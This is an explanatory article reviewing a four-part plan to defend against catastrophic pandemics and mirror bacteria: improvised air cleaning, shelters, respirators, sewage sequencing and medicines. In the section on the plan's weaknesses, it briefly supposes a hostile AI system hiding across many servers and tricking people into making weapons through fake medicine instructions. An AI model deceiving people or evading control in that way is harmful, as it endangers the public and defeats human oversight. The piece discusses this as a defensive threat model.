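With one air change an hour, a 30-fold reduction in airborne pathogens requires a killing rate of 29 per hour. In a sealed room with no new pathogens arriving, the same rate would achieve a 10,000-fold reduction in about 19 minutes. In the ventilated room, the reduction never exceeds 30-fold because incoming air keeps bringing in more pathogens. Halving the ventilation would raise that limit to 59-fold at the same killing rate.

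The formula also shows that glycol and positive pressure work against each other. A fan blowing 1,200 cubic feet a minute into a house of 500 cubic metres changes the air about four times an hour, which would cut the benefit of the same vapour to around eightfold and use up the glycol faster. Portable air cleaners face the same limit, since they remove particles from air already indoors but don't stop contaminated air from coming in. Portland State University's *The Cocoon* describes one made from a box fan and a large fabric sock, which worked in chamber and field tests.

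Snyder-Beattie estimates that the United States makes about 80,000 tonnes of triethylene glycol a year, based on the country's share of world production of a related chemical. Keeping the vapour in the air all year would take between 0.5 and 30 grams per cubic metre of building. The range is wide because the concentration needed is uncertain by a factor of ten and ventilation varies about sixfold between buildings. At 30 grams, the supply would cover 2.7 billion cubic metres, slightly less than the volume of all US industrial buildings. At 0.5 grams, it would cover 160 billion, nearly twice the volume of all the country's industrial, commercial and residential buildings. Covering all of these buildings would require using less than 0.9 grams per cubic metre, near the bottom of the range.

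In the interview, Snyder-Beattie demonstrated propylene glycol, which is used in stage fog and vapes. The supply estimate is for triethylene glycol, which the gas industry uses to process natural gas. He distinguishes the two in the conversation, but the clip that opens the episode runs his sentences together, so he seems to be describing the supply of propylene glycol. Diverting triethylene glycol to homes might leave gas processors short of it when power stations need the gas.

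Snyder-Beattie calls the vapour "just outrageously safe", though he wants more studies of chronic exposure. A theatre audience breathes it for an evening, but families, including babies and people with asthma, would breathe it day and night for months. There is also less evidence that cleaning the air prevents illness than that it removes microbes. Houle's *Study Reveals Evidence Gaps in Air Cleaning Technologies for Respiratory Infection Prevention* summarises a review of nearly 700 studies, published between 1929 and 2024, of filters, ultraviolet systems and similar technologies. Researchers had not tested most of the technologies on people, and knew little about their possible harms.

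### Far-UVC and surface disinfectants

Far-UVC is short-wavelength ultraviolet light that inactivates microbes and may be suitable for occupied rooms. Like glycol, it raises the killing rate in the formula above, but a draught can't blow it away and it doesn't need refilling. Snyder-Beattie includes it in his longer-term plans. He wants more studies and more people trying it out, but doubts that lamps could be everywhere within two years. Wiblin added that they are expensive and hard to make in large numbers.

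These are reasons to install far-UVC before an emergency rather than count on it during one. A hospital that bought lamps to reduce ordinary infections would already have them when a pandemic began. A colleague of Snyder-Beattie's would welcome a push to clean indoor air before a pandemic, but considers improvised methods more neglected and quicker to develop.

Surfaces are easier to treat than air because nobody has to breathe the disinfectant. Bleach and ethanol both work. Snyder-Beattie calculates in his essay that US ethanol production would let every household disinfect its whole floor almost four times a day, but the output he assumes, 550 million tonnes a year, appears to be about ten times too high. US plants make roughly 16 billion gallons a year, or under 50 million tonnes, which would be enough to disinfect every floor about once every three days.

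Hypochlorous acid could make up the difference. People can make it at home by running an electric current through salt water. Snyder-Beattie says the acid is safe on skin, but not in the eyes. Cleaning all the floors in an average house would take 100 to 200 grams of salt a day, and the US produces nearly a kilogram per household per day.

Critical workers coming home would bring contamination in on their clothes and skin. Snyder-Beattie suggests it may be safest for power plant staff to live at the plant. Otherwise they could undress and disinfect their clothes in an improvised airlock, while filters remove any contamination that gets past it.

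### Purpose-built shelters

Finland and Switzerland have gone furthest in preparing shelters in advance. Snyder-Beattie says all their citizens have access to bomb shelters that are also built to withstand biological and chemical threats. These shelters could protect millions of people until the food ran out, but the two countries have only about 0.2% of the world's population.

A shelter designer with a start-up has proposed a much cheaper option, with materials costing less than $10,000 per person. It is a plastic tent kept inflated by air that has passed through several HEPA filters in a row. The tent stands inside a garage, warehouse or other large building, because gusts of wind can exert more than 100 pascals and might otherwise push contaminated air in. *Surviving Mirror Life* suggests a minimum pressure for most houses of a quarter of that, so a strong gust could push contaminated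 air into a house kept at the minimum.

The designer aims for a 14-log reduction, which means the filters let through fewer than one bacterium in 100 trillion. This target assumes that the outside air holds about 10 million live bacteria per cubic metre, the highest concentration the designer found on record for dust storms, and that all of them are dangerous. Four people would draw in somewhat under 100,000 cubic metres of air over a year, carrying up to a trillion bacteria, so a 14-log reduction would give a 99% chance that none gets in. Cold War tests at Los Alamos of filters in series for plutonium dust found an average reduction of 12 logs and a worst case of 10. The designer believes that more filters would reach 14, but the tests did not show this.

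Materials and supplies for six people cost $46,400, or about $7,700 each, excluding labour. Sheltering 340 million Americans at that price would cost $2.6 trillion. The design could protect a small group, and its designer presents it as only one part of a wider response. A whole population would need something closer to what people already have at home.

### Clean rooms and respirators from household goods

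Snyder-Beattie's colleague reports that members of the team have tried making a clean room with only tape and towels. In what the colleague calls "slapdash preliminary tests", they reduced particles of the hardest-to-filter sizes about 30-fold. The goal is to have a peer-reviewed guide by the end of 2027 that untrained households can follow to achieve a 1,000-fold reduction for at least seven days. The model for the guide is *Nuclear War Survival Skills* by Kearny (1987), a self-help manual that Oak Ridge National Laboratory first published in 1979.

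The test got halfway to the target on a logarithmic scale, but reaching the target would mean letting in about 33 times fewer particles. The gap may be smaller than that, because the 1,000-fold target covers all particles up to 10 micrometres across, and many of those are easier to catch than the ones in the test. On the other hand, a family doing this for the first time would have to keep it up at home for a week, which is harder than a short trial run by people who study the problem.

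Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team lists a post called "It may be possible to improvise a high grade bioshelter" in *Introducing Defenses in Depth*, and the cautious title fits the evidence. Two members of the team, Aman Patel and Adin Richards, run a project stream at MATS, a research fellowship programme. Suggested projects include collecting data on improvised filters and household fans, and looking for flaws in clean-room instructions. Researchers would need most of this information to write a reliable guide.

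Measuring how well the filtration works is also hard. Professional particle counters cost thousands of dollars, while a cheap sensor covers a range of only about 500 to 1,000-fold, barely enough to test the target. *High Dynamic Range DIY Air Testing* (jefftk, 2026) proposes placing one sensor in very dirty air, one behind a moderate filter, one behind a HEPA filter and one in the clean room. Comparing each sensor with the next gives a ratio, and multiplying the ratios gives the total reduction. In an idealised example, reductions of 20, 167 and 30-fold combine to about 100,000-fold.

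The team also wants instructions for making respirators at home, in case the stockpiles run short. Snyder-Beattie's essay describes a powered version in which a vacuum cleaner or car blower, running on household batteries, pushes air through insulation fibre into a hood made from a plastic bag. The goal is a tested design that gives untrained people 1,000-fold protection for four hours, using only things found in more than 80% of US households. That is ten times the protection he expects from a typical elastomeric mask. But only about 70% of US houses have fibreglass insulation, so his own design would miss the 80% target unless people shared materials.

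### Whether a thousandfold reduction is enough

A reader of the colleague's list questioned the 1,000-fold target. If a single particle can kill and people should face a lifetime risk below 1%, a protected person can inhale an average of only 0.01 infectious particles in total. A 1,000-fold reduction achieves this only where an unprotected person would inhale at most about ten.

Someone who breathes 20 cubic metres of air a day breathes about 22,000 in three years, so a limit of ten infectious particles over that time allows only one in every 2,200 cubic metres of outdoor air. Ordinary outdoor air can contain thousands to millions of bacteria per cubic metre. Even at the low end of that range, no more than about one in two million of them could be mirror bacteria.

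A reply on behalf of the team gave three reasons the target could still be useful. Mirror bacteria would have to compete for food, and even the most common airborne species is often only a small share of the total. The infectious dose may be more than one bacterium, because the airways trap and clear particles, although the team is very unsure and some natural infections start from very few bacteria. And the clean room has to keep people alive for only a year or a few years, until better protection or medicines arrive.

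The last reason helps least, because shortening the exposure from 60 years to three reduces the dose only 20-fold. The infectious dose could matter far more. If outdoor air held one mirror bacterium per cubic metre, a person in a room with air 1,000 times cleaner would inhale about 22 in three years. That would almost certainly be fatal if a single bacterium were enough to cause a fatal infection, but the risk would be about 2% if each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one. In the designer's dust-storm case, the same person would inhale 200,000 a day. A thousandfold reduction is therefore a reasonable first target for buying time, but nobody yet knows whether it would keep people alive.

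### Keeping the power on

Another reader pointed out that nearly all of this depends on electricity. When the power fails, the fans stop, the pressure drops and unfiltered air comes in. Generators, portable batteries, electric cars and rooftop solar panels could help, and the reader also suggested bicycles. A sealed room or a towel soaked in glycol needs no power, but the room gets stuffy and the towel offers much less protection. Anyone with a respirator could wear it during a short outage.

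Preventing longer outages would depend on critical workers keeping the grid running, so Snyder-Beattie considers biohardening of little use without masks. He also worries about an attacker who combines a pathogen with nuclear strikes, which could destroy the infrastructure these rooms rely on. He says the plan is not robust to such an attack.

### Food if the crops die

People sheltering from an environment-to-human threat that also kills crops would eventually run out of food. Snyder-Beattie's 500-year plan for feeding the United States on gas-eating bacteria would use about 15% of the country's gas production and 6% of its electricity. Companies already grow such bacteria to feed farmed fish. People eating them would probably need added vitamins and minerals.

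The $500 billion for the plant is roughly $1,500 per American. Spread over the 18-month changeover, it comes to about $330 billion a year, around 1% of the US economy. The country could afford this, but it would also need enough tanks, electrical equipment and builders. Many of the builders would be working in contaminated air, so the country would need respirators for them as well as for the people who keep today's infrastructure running. Wiblin doubted that the conversion could happen quickly enough to feed everyone.

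How long the food would last depends heavily on the season. Snyder-Beattie's correction suggests it might last closer to six years if the crops died just after a harvest instead of at the worst point in the year. His colleague wants at least three major industrial economies to increase their food stocks by 25% by the end of 2027, which would give the US another four and a half months in the worst case. Many European countries have only about six months of food, so the same increase would give them about six more weeks. Countries with little gas of their own would need imports, or stopgaps such as turning wood into sugar, which the non-profit ALLFED has studied.

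## Early detection, medicines and the response to the whole plan

Respirators and clean rooms only help people who know they need them. At present the warning usually comes from hospitals. Doctors see a cluster of patients whose symptoms they cannot explain, run the standard tests, and send a sample to a national laboratory if nothing matches. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that this sometimes works surprisingly well. Scientists sequenced the COVID-19 virus within two weeks of the first cluster in Wuhan. By one estimate, 2,500 to 6,100 of the city's 11 million people, or at most 0.06%, had caught the virus by ten days after scientists identified it.

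Hospitals can miss a disease even when people feel ill. When COVID-19 reached Seattle during flu season, doctors sent patients home without testing them. A pathogen with a long symptom-free period is much harder to detect, because carriers have no reason to see a doctor during that time. HIV spread for decades before scientists discovered it in the 1980s. Snyder-Beattie worries that an airborne pathogen with a similar delay could infect most of the world before the first patients became seriously ill.

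### Sequencing sewage and nasal swabs

The third pillar is detecting such a pathogen in people who feel well. The main method is metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for one known pathogen. Coefficient Giving funds the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a Boston project renamed SecureBio Detection in 2026. The project belongs to CASPER, a US network that sequences sewage from treatment plants. Laboratory staff prepare each sample to reduce irrelevant genetic material, and a sequencer reads billions of short fragments. Software then flags any that look engineered or out of place. AI models check the flagged fragments first, which has cut human reviewers' work by about 80%, according to SecureBio (2026).

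The project needs so many fragments because very few come from any one virus. In a week when 1% of the people in an area caught COVID-19, the virus accounted for only about one in 7.7 million fragments. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) describes 1,206 samples the network took from 27 sites over two years. By March 2026, the network's data totaled 1.3 trillion reads, more than half of all the sewage sequencing of this kind in the main public archive.

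Nasal swabs need less sequencing, but they cover only the people who agree to give one. In Boston, a project's staff put out a sign in a busy place, and passers-by swab their own noses for a small payment and drop the swabs in a shared container. The project had collected over 16,000 swabs by March 2026.

Both methods have found real infections. The sewage network has detected measles 21 times, and its first detection of wild measles came from a single case in an area of more than a million people. SecureBio says it doesn't yet know how many measles cases the network missed. In one Missouri city, the project found influenza C at about the same level as influenza A, though few laboratories test for influenza C because they think it is rare.

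### How much warning it buys

Suppose infections double every three days at first. Growth slows as the pathogen runs out of people to infect, so the quantity that keeps doubling is the ratio of people who have caught it to people who haven't. If a share *p* of the population has caught it when the alarm goes off, the time left until half have caught it is:

days = 3 × log₂((1 − *p*)/*p*)

| Share infected at the alarm | Days until half are infected | Sequencing needed, compared with 1% |
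|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17 | half |
| 1% | 20 | the same |
| 0.1% | 30 | 10 times |
| 0.01% | 40 | 100 times |

Each tenfold improvement in detection sensitivity gives about ten more days of warning and needs roughly ten times as much sequencing. Snyder-Beattie wants the world to recognise any new pathogen at least a month before most people have caught it, which means detecting it when about 0.1% have. He thinks initial programmes could achieve this by the end of 2027 for less than about $100 million a year.

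In August 2025 he expected the project to reach about 1% by the end of that year, which he called "not very good". SecureBio's 2026 updates give no percentage to compare with his forecast, but earlier estimates suggest that he was too optimistic about some viruses. *Scaling the NAO's Stealth Pathogen Early-Warning System* estimates about 2% for a virus shed like influenza A, if the project sequences about 75 billion pairs of reads a week. In 2026, SecureBio was still trying to raise its weekly average to 80 billion. For an engineered virus shed like the one that causes COVID-19, the project once estimated that it could reach 0.2% with only 25 billion pairs a week. Together, the two estimates imply that the same amount of sequencing would detect the COVID-like virus at about a thirtieth of the prevalence needed to detect the flu-like one.

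The delay between taking a sample and getting a result matters as much as the amount of sequencing. The 0.2% estimate was based on a delay of about five days, but SecureBio usually took 14 in 2026. Infections would double three more times in the extra nine days, turning 0.2% into about 1.6%. The network's fastest result so far, for measles in March 2026, took seven days. The OpenAI Foundation has since given SecureBio $17.2 million to cut the usual delay to three days, sequence more and collect swabs in three more cities. Saving 11 days would give slightly more warning than ten times as much sequencing, and SecureBio expects most of the saving to come from better transport, automation and data handling, with little new research. SecureBio also tests OpenAI's models for biological risk. It says a separate team does this work and that the grant can pay only for detection.

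Snyder-Beattie's budget for detection looks plausible for the sequencing alone. At just under $1,000 per billion pairs, sequencing 80 billion pairs a week costs about $4 million a year. Detecting a flu-like virus when 0.1% of people have caught it, instead of 2%, would take 20 times as much sequencing, or about $80 million a year. IFP, a US think tank, has proposed that the federal government spend up to $100 million a year on a similar system. These percentages cover only people in the areas the network samples. If a pandemic began elsewhere, more of the world would have caught it before the alarm.

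Sequencing sewage is a poor way to discover a disease that quickly makes people ill. Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues (2026) modelled three detection methods in *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* and found that environmental sampling was the fastest overall but lost its advantage when a disease was highly transmissible or caused obvious symptoms. Snyder-Beattie agrees that hospital surveillance is more likely to contain an outbreak. He also sees no need for a special detector for mirror bacteria, because dying forests and animals would be hard to miss.

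### Whether anyone would act, and who could afford it

Snyder-Beattie points out that by the end of the Second World War, Japan was spending 76% of its GDP on the war and the United States 41%. If the US put half of today's output into fighting a pandemic, each extra day of warning would allow another $40–50 billion of effort. A reader of the essay asked how many people would take drastic action on hearing that something strange was spreading in the wastewater but making nobody ill, and Snyder-Beattie's case for early warning depends partly on the answer.

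But those governments were fighting enemies they could see. Officials who had only a genetic sequence would want to know whether the pathogen harmed people, which could take years to learn with a disease like HIV. They would be more likely to start with cheaper steps, such as making a targeted test, finding carriers and starting work on a vaccine. SecureBio is discussing how to get a validated test sooner after a new threat is identified. Snyder-Beattie's colleague thinks governments also need to work out how to get from a first signal to a full response.

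A scientist in Nigeria raised a different problem, which is that much of the country has no central sewers and sequencing supplies are expensive. They had proposed sampling military barracks, most of which do have central sewers, but could not find funding. Someone from the Boston project suggested nasal swabs and a cheaper type of sequencer, which the scientist's laboratory already had, and offered to share the project's ethics paperwork. The two sides began discussing a pilot in the city of Jos. Swabs may solve the sewer problem, but someone would still have to keep paying for supplies in places where a new disease might first appear.

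### Why medicines come last

Snyder-Beattie expects medicines to end the crisis, but he expects other defenses to come first. The COVID-19 vaccines took almost a year, and an international effort now aims to cut that to 100 days. But by his figure, the omicron variant infected about 80% of China's population within six weeks.

If the alarm goes off when 0.1% of the population has been infected and infections keep doubling every three days, a 100-day vaccine arrives about 70 days after half the population has caught the disease. For the vaccine to arrive by the halfway point, respirators and distancing would have to lengthen the doubling time to about ten days, or to 15 if the alarm goes off at 1%. People would then still need to be vaccinated. If masks worked as well as the measles calculation suggests, infections would fall, and the vaccine could take longer.

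Some threats might not have a vaccine. Researchers have been trying to make an HIV vaccine for 40 years, and bacteria are generally harder to vaccinate against than viruses. The anthrax vaccine, for example, takes five doses. Soviet scientists worked on weapons that could overcome existing vaccines and drugs, so Snyder-Beattie doubts that anyone can prepare the right medicine before knowing what the threat is. He wants more money for new antivirals and antibiotics, which few people are designing.

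Snyder-Beattie is more hopeful about the longer run because of his "wrench hypothesis", that anything that copies itself must contain delicate machinery, which some simple molecule can always jam, like a wrench in a set of gears. He came up with the idea while wondering whether anything could stop a self-copying nanobot. Antibiotics already work this way, by sticking to parts that bacteria need. Viruses borrow most of their machinery from the cells they infect, but they also make at least one or two parts of their own, and most antivirals target those. The defender acts after the attacker and can use several molecules at once. An attacker could also design molecules that jam human bodies, but those would be ordinary poisons, which do not spread by themselves.

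He calls the hypothesis "somewhat speculative". He imagines AI tools that would read a new pathogen's sequence, work out what its parts do, design thousands of molecules to block them, and discard any that were toxic or slow to make. He says there are many bottlenecks, and that nobody could build such a system in two and a half years.

The hypothesis is only that a suitable molecule exists. Even if that is true, someone would still have to find the molecule, check that it was safe, and make enough for everyone. For mirror bacteria, manufacturing could be the hardest step, since the US doesn't make nearly enough antibiotics to cover everyone.

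A reader of the colleague's project list argued that it favoured cheap measures over expensive ones that would matter most, especially the industrial capacity to develop and distribute vaccines and antibiotics quickly. The colleague ranked medicines second because they take so long to develop, test, make and deliver, and because drug research already attracts a lot of money. A few million dollars would probably achieve more in clean-room testing, where Snyder-Beattie knew of nobody working full-time in 2025. But the reader has a point about governments, which can afford factories as well as masks. The plan needs medicine to end the crisis, so new factories that supplied it sooner would shorten the time people spend in respirators and sealed rooms.

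### What could break the plan

When Wiblin asked for the plan's biggest weakness, Snyder-Beattie first named human error. Much of the plan works only in theory. Nobody on his team had properly tested how well the masks fit after eight or ten hours, and he had never worn one for a full working week, though the team planned to try. An attack might also coincide with other disasters. The Soviet Union intended to use biological weapons after a nuclear strike, and a hostile AI might add cyberattacks or drones. Stored masks would still work after a nuclear strike and would help protect against fallout.

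The plan also assumes that somebody stops the attacker. Wiblin asked what would happen if a new disease arrived every month. Snyder-Beattie replied that powerful countries would crush a state that did this, and that a terrorist would struggle to continue with the whole world searching for them. He was less sure about an AI system, which could hide across many servers and might trick people into making the next weapon by giving them instructions supposedly for medicines. Respirators and filters would work equally well against a second airborne pathogen, but each new disease would need its own medicine, so people might have to keep wearing respirators for years.

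Wiblin suggested that a plan with four parts has four ways to fail. Snyder-Beattie answered that not every threat requires all four:

| Threat | Respirators | Protected buildings | Early sequencing | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-to-human, quick symptoms | essential | useful | hospitals may notice first | needed to end it |
| Human-to-human, long symptom-free period | essential once people know | useful | essential | needed to end it |
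| Environment-to-human, such as mirror bacteria | essential | essential | little needed | needed to end it |

His answer reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because at least two of the pillars have to work against each threat. Respirators appear in every row, so failing to stockpile them would do the most damage.

Protecting one country may not be enough. Some COVID-19 vaccines had more than 200 components from many countries, so even a well-protected country could be unable to make medicine if its suppliers collapsed. Snyder-Beattie argues that people are usually generous to their neighbours in disasters, but he can imagine violence between a protected country and an unprotected one.

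### Keeping a pathogen out at the border

A researcher who studies how islands handled COVID-19 pointed out that the essay leaves out border closures, which could let countries such as New Zealand, Australia, Japan and Taiwan keep a pathogen out while others looked for a cure. In the researcher's analysis of 193 jurisdictions, those that tried to exclude or eliminate COVID-19 had fewer deaths than expected in 2020 and 2021, after adjusting for age. Their economies grew at broadly the same rate as the others.

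Geography and good government probably explain some of that success, since both make it easier to close a border and keep it closed. Still, the results support exclusion as another way to gain time. It requires plans more than equipment, but it also needs a very early warning. By the time a pathogen has infected 0.1% of the world's population, or about eight million people, it has probably reached every well-connected country. Even if the third pillar met its target, the alarm would often come too late for the islands. Exclusion is therefore more promising against a disease that hospitals notice quickly. Closing a border to travellers would be less effective against a pathogen that animals or dust could carry in.

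### Where the money and people have gone

Snyder-Beattie said that prevention might not always take most of his budget, because the four pillars could use much more money and attract other donors. In his essay, he estimates that the first three will cost less than $1 billion by the end of 2027. The colleague is excited about prevention but thinks that, apart from stopping mirror bacteria, it is more likely to fall short than projects such as stockpiling masks. There is a good case for funding both, because safeguards on DNA orders and AI models have to stop every serious attempt, and a stockpile helps only if one gets through.

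The colleague's 2026 list turned much of the plan into ten projects with deadlines. It calls for mask stockpiles, clean rooms, homemade respirators, cheap particle sensors and larger food reserves. It also calls for laws against mirror life, a permanent team to test the safeguards of DNA suppliers and AI companies, demonstrations that show policymakers what AI can do in biology, more public awareness, and recruiters to find leaders for this work. The colleague wanted each project to have a capable leader by the end of 2026.

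The field may be growing, but it's hard to tell from the two counts. Snyder-Beattie said in 2025 that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on the worst cases, and the colleague counted about 160 in 2026. The colleague included everyone at organisations that focus on biological threats to human survival, even those with different motives. Snyder-Beattie didn't say whom he had counted, so some of the increase may come from a broader definition.

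The plan has been most popular within effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and includes many of the field's funders and researchers. On the movement's forum, readers praised the essay and questioned its logistics. A new Frontier Biodefense Fellowship, which planned to take at least 20 people, based its case on the four pillars and estimated that fewer than 30 people might be working specifically on defences of this kind. Some readers downvoted its case, and a commenter asked them to explain why. BlueDot has also taken up the plan. *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026), published on BlueDot's blog, draws on the four pillars for its own scheme, which adds layers for delaying attacks, building the field and changing policy.

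Few public-health or biodefence specialists outside that movement appear to have publicly reviewed the whole plan, and no government appears to have responded to it. Snyder-Beattie said in the interview that officials who looked at elastomeric respirators thought they made sense, but that his team had hardly discussed the wider plan with anyone. The colleague thinks public-health experts have mostly treated engineered threats as a low priority, while biodefence experts have concentrated on battlefield weapons. Emergency managers, hospital directors and others who would have to carry out the plan have therefore given it little scrutiny.

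Governments are paying for related work for their own reasons. In October 2026 the UK put £100 million into an AI biosecurity laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic added up to £200 million in credits and access to their models (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). The laboratory will use AI to help detect biological threats and develop vaccines, according to *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* (Moon, 2026). Those aims overlap with the plan's last two pillars, but not with the masks and clean rooms.
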